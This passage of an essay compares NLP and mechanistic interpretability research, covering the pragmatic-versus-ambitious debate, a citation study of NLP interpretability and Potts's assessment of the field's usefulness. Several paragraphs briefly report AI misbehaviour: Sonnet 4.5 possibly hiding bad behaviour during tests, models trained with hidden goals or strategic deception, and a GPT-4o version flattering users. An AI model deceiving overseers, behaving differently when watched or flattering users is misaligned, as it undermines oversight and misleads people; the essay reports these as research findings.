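Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that claims of its failure are greatly exaggerated, and points to steady progress towards simpler and more rigorously faithful circuits. This includes his team's work on circuit sparsity, in which they train networks with few connections so that the circuits are easier to follow. He thinks knowing the mechanism matters most when several explanations fit a model's behavior and further observation can't easily distinguish them.

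The test-taking model illustrates his point. The rise from 0% to 8% could mean that Sonnet 4.5 had been hiding bad behaviour during tests, or that a clumsy intervention made the model behave worse in general. Google DeepMind describes the same difficulty in verifying such results. A full account of the mechanism would show which explanation is right, but no one has produced one for any large model. One reader of Gao's post disliked the habit of saying how good something would be when it is probably impossible.

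Other critics object to planning research around its expected benefits. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argued that open-ended curiosity drives most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have explained in advance how understanding mechanics or evolution would change the world, let alone promised results within ten years. Another reader replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps. They may both be right, since a few large discoveries can matter more than many small ones. But Newton and Darwin are selected examples, because people whose curiosity led nowhere are mostly forgotten. Nanda's team leaves some room for curiosity, recommending about two weeks of free exploration followed by a search for a task that can test what it found.

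*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 critique, predicts that researchers who try to improve both understanding and a measured result will end up pursuing only the measurement. Nanda's team warns of a similar danger. A lie detector that catches a model only when it openly writes "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and miss strategic deception completely. The team advises researchers to keep checking whether the measure still tracks the goal, but that takes some understanding of how the measure might fail.

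The pragmatic and ambitious positions are closer than their titles suggest. Google DeepMind calls full reverse engineering one bet among several and does not want it to stop, though it would judge that work, too, by results on tasks. Such a task can itself be about understanding, as in a study where researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and others who did not know the goal tried to discover it. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* presents a third approach and argues that each side gets something important right and misses something else. Barez and colleagues list pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as two of six current orientations.

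A less friendly commenter, who had doubted mechanistic interpretability for years and had left it out of a 2021 list of problems in machine learning safety, called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blamed the community's admiration for Olah. The commenter also thanked Nanda for changing direction publicly, since most people do so quietly. The commenter deserves some credit for being sceptical early. But the pivot came from a team that had tried the ambitious programme and published its disappointing results, and a prediction that a hard project will fail is right fairly often, whatever the reasons behind it.

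In 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote that the AI alignment community might one day turn away from mechanistic interpretability and take some generous resources with it. By the end of 2025, a leading safety team had turned away from the field's founding goal, though it still studied model internals.

### The same test for NLP

If newcomers are judged by what their methods achieved, NLP interpretability should be too. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) measured the field's influence by building a citation network of 185,384 papers and surveying 138 people in NLP, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability or analysis. The network included everything published at ACL and EMNLP between 2018 and 2023, along with the papers it cited and the papers that cited it.

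The number of interpretability papers at the two conferences grew from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, the fastest growth among the established tracks compared. A randomly chosen interpretability paper from 2023 would have more citations than a randomly chosen machine translation paper from that year 57.1% of the time. Most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the subfield, but the same was true of other tracks.

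The survey also found that interpretability research had influence beyond the subfield. Among respondents who did not work on interpretability, 60% said it gave them research ideas and 65% said it changed how they thought about what models can do. Most respondents thought progress in NLP over the previous five years would have been slower without it, but not impossible. Interpretability researchers rated its effect on progress lower than others did, perhaps because they know its weaknesses better, or because they were judging the average paper while outsiders remember the best ones.

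NLP interpretability research has helped people develop new methods, but it has had less influence on the most important models and datasets. Over a third of the papers outside the subfield that drew heavily on its ten most cited works proposed new methods, including ways to reduce bias and to choose the examples in a prompt. However, 28 of the 50 most cited papers outside interpretability were not strongly influenced by any interpretability paper, according to an automatic classification of their citations.

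The evidence has gaps that limit any comparison of the two communities. Mosbach and colleagues left out BlackboxNLP, the machine learning conferences and the forums, so they missed each community's main venues. They sorted most papers into topics with an imperfect classifier. PhD students made up 41.3% of their survey respondents. They also counted any paper that tries to deepen understanding of NLP systems, which covers much more than the work on attention, probes and neurons. No one has published a matching study of mechanistic interpretability, so we cannot tell from these figures which group had more influence.

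The respondents' complaints closely resemble the later self-criticism at Google DeepMind. When asked in the spring of 2024 what was missing, a quarter of those who answered named a big picture or unified understanding. The next most common concerns were practical usefulness, improvements to models and findings that someone could act on. One in ten mentioned the lack of agreement on reliable methods, which NLP researchers had debated extensively for the previous eight years.

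NLP researchers also forget their past. Mosbach and colleagues cite one study that found most references in NLP papers were no more than five years old, and another that found NLP was becoming more insular. In 2023, a five-year window would just include the first BlackboxNLP workshop, held in 2018. It would miss Jeffrey Elman's 1991 work tracing how a recurrent network's activations moved as it read a sentence, and the work soon afterwards that extracted small rule-based machines from trained networks. Barez and colleagues regard both as forerunners of the present field. They also think the attention dispute resembled earlier arguments about saliency maps, so some NLP researchers seem to have had to learn for themselves that a convincing picture may not be an explanation.

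NLP terminology was no more precise. Saphra and Wiegreffe compare "mechanistic" with several similarly vague terms from the NLP community's history. But unlike mechanistic interpretability researchers, NLP researchers submitted to the same conferences as their critics, as in the attention dispute.

### Has any of it helped?

Potts comes from the NLP side and has worked closely with mechanistic interpretability researchers. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), written for a meeting organised by Anthropic and Goodfire, answers common doubts about the whole field without dividing it by community. Potts replies to people who think large networks are too complicated to understand that biologists seem undaunted, even though they study systems they did not build and cannot inspect as easily.

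Potts thinks it is unfair to say that interpretability has never improved a model. In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a new attribution method to design an image classifier that outperformed its competitors. More recently, the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, which process text without a transformer's attention. This second example came directly from the circuit researchers' taste for small mechanisms. Other people learned from an unusual pattern in toy models what an alternative to the transformer had to be able to do. But Potts is an advocate choosing his best cases, and he also counts informal analysis by engineers as interpretability, which makes success easier to find.

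Potts is much less confident about safety. In 2025, a version of GPT-4o became extremely flattering to its users. OpenAI found the problem by observing what the model said and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit for flattery or saw warning signs in the model's activations. Potts wrote in August 2025 that he still had no success story to point to.

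A few months later, Google DeepMind offered the work on Sonnet 4.5 as something close to one. It meets part of his standard, because behavioural tests had stopped working and researchers repaired them by intervening on the model's activations. They did so without identifying a circuit and with what the DeepMind team calls a highly incomplete understanding. The work is therefore more a success for this kind of intervention, which both communities use, than for reverse engineering.

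Potts and Nanda's team both want researchers to study problems people care about. But Potts recommends that the field "diversify away from AI safety", partly so that more people join it, whereas Nanda's team wants researchers who share its goals to concentrate on safety. NLP interpretability already had the diversity Potts recommends, since it studied grammar, bias and translation, but for years it struggled to attract the students and money that safety did.

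### What the newcomers added

The newcomers' most distinctive contribution was their ambition to recover whole algorithms. NLP researchers had already traced behaviour to a few heads, but the work on the circuit for "Mary" and "John" also explained, imperfectly, how such heads work together, and it gave later critics something definite to test. Limited reading may even have helped the newcomers stay ambitious. By 2022, some NLP researchers had argued that no one could reduce a large model to the sum of its neurons, and a newcomer who believed this might never have started. This is a guess about people's motives, though, and would be hard to check.

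They also supplied tools and words that the other side adopted. Respondents to Mosbach and colleagues' survey named Anthropic's description of the residual stream and the study of "Mary" and "John" among the work that had influenced them. They also named a 2021 NLP paper by Mor Geva and colleagues that described feedforward networks as a kind of memory. Useful metaphors spread between the two communities fairly quickly.

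Mechanistic interpretability also grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds within five years, according to Wiblin. Saphra and Wiegreffe, though critical, credit its members with the whole field's new popularity. The money and students came largely because of the community's distinctive concern about catastrophic risk, so the field might not have received them if it had simply joined the ACL in 2020.

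Nobody can say how much the separation harmed research, because it happened only once and coincided with the arrival of GPT-3, a rush of researchers from vision to language, and a sharp rise in spending on AI safety. A united field would have had different members who read different papers. They might have tried integrated gradients on circuits a year earlier and compared SAEs with simple probes before building larger SAEs. Or they might have spent those years improving probes and never looked for a circuit.

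Teams that drew on both communities offer some evidence about the value of contact. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, for example, quickly recognised an old formula in a new setting. But they worked in 2024, when both literatures existed, and people who choose to work across a divide probably already read more widely than most. Their success suggests that contact was useful by then, but it is little evidence of what contact would have produced in 2020, before the circuit researchers had any results on language to share.
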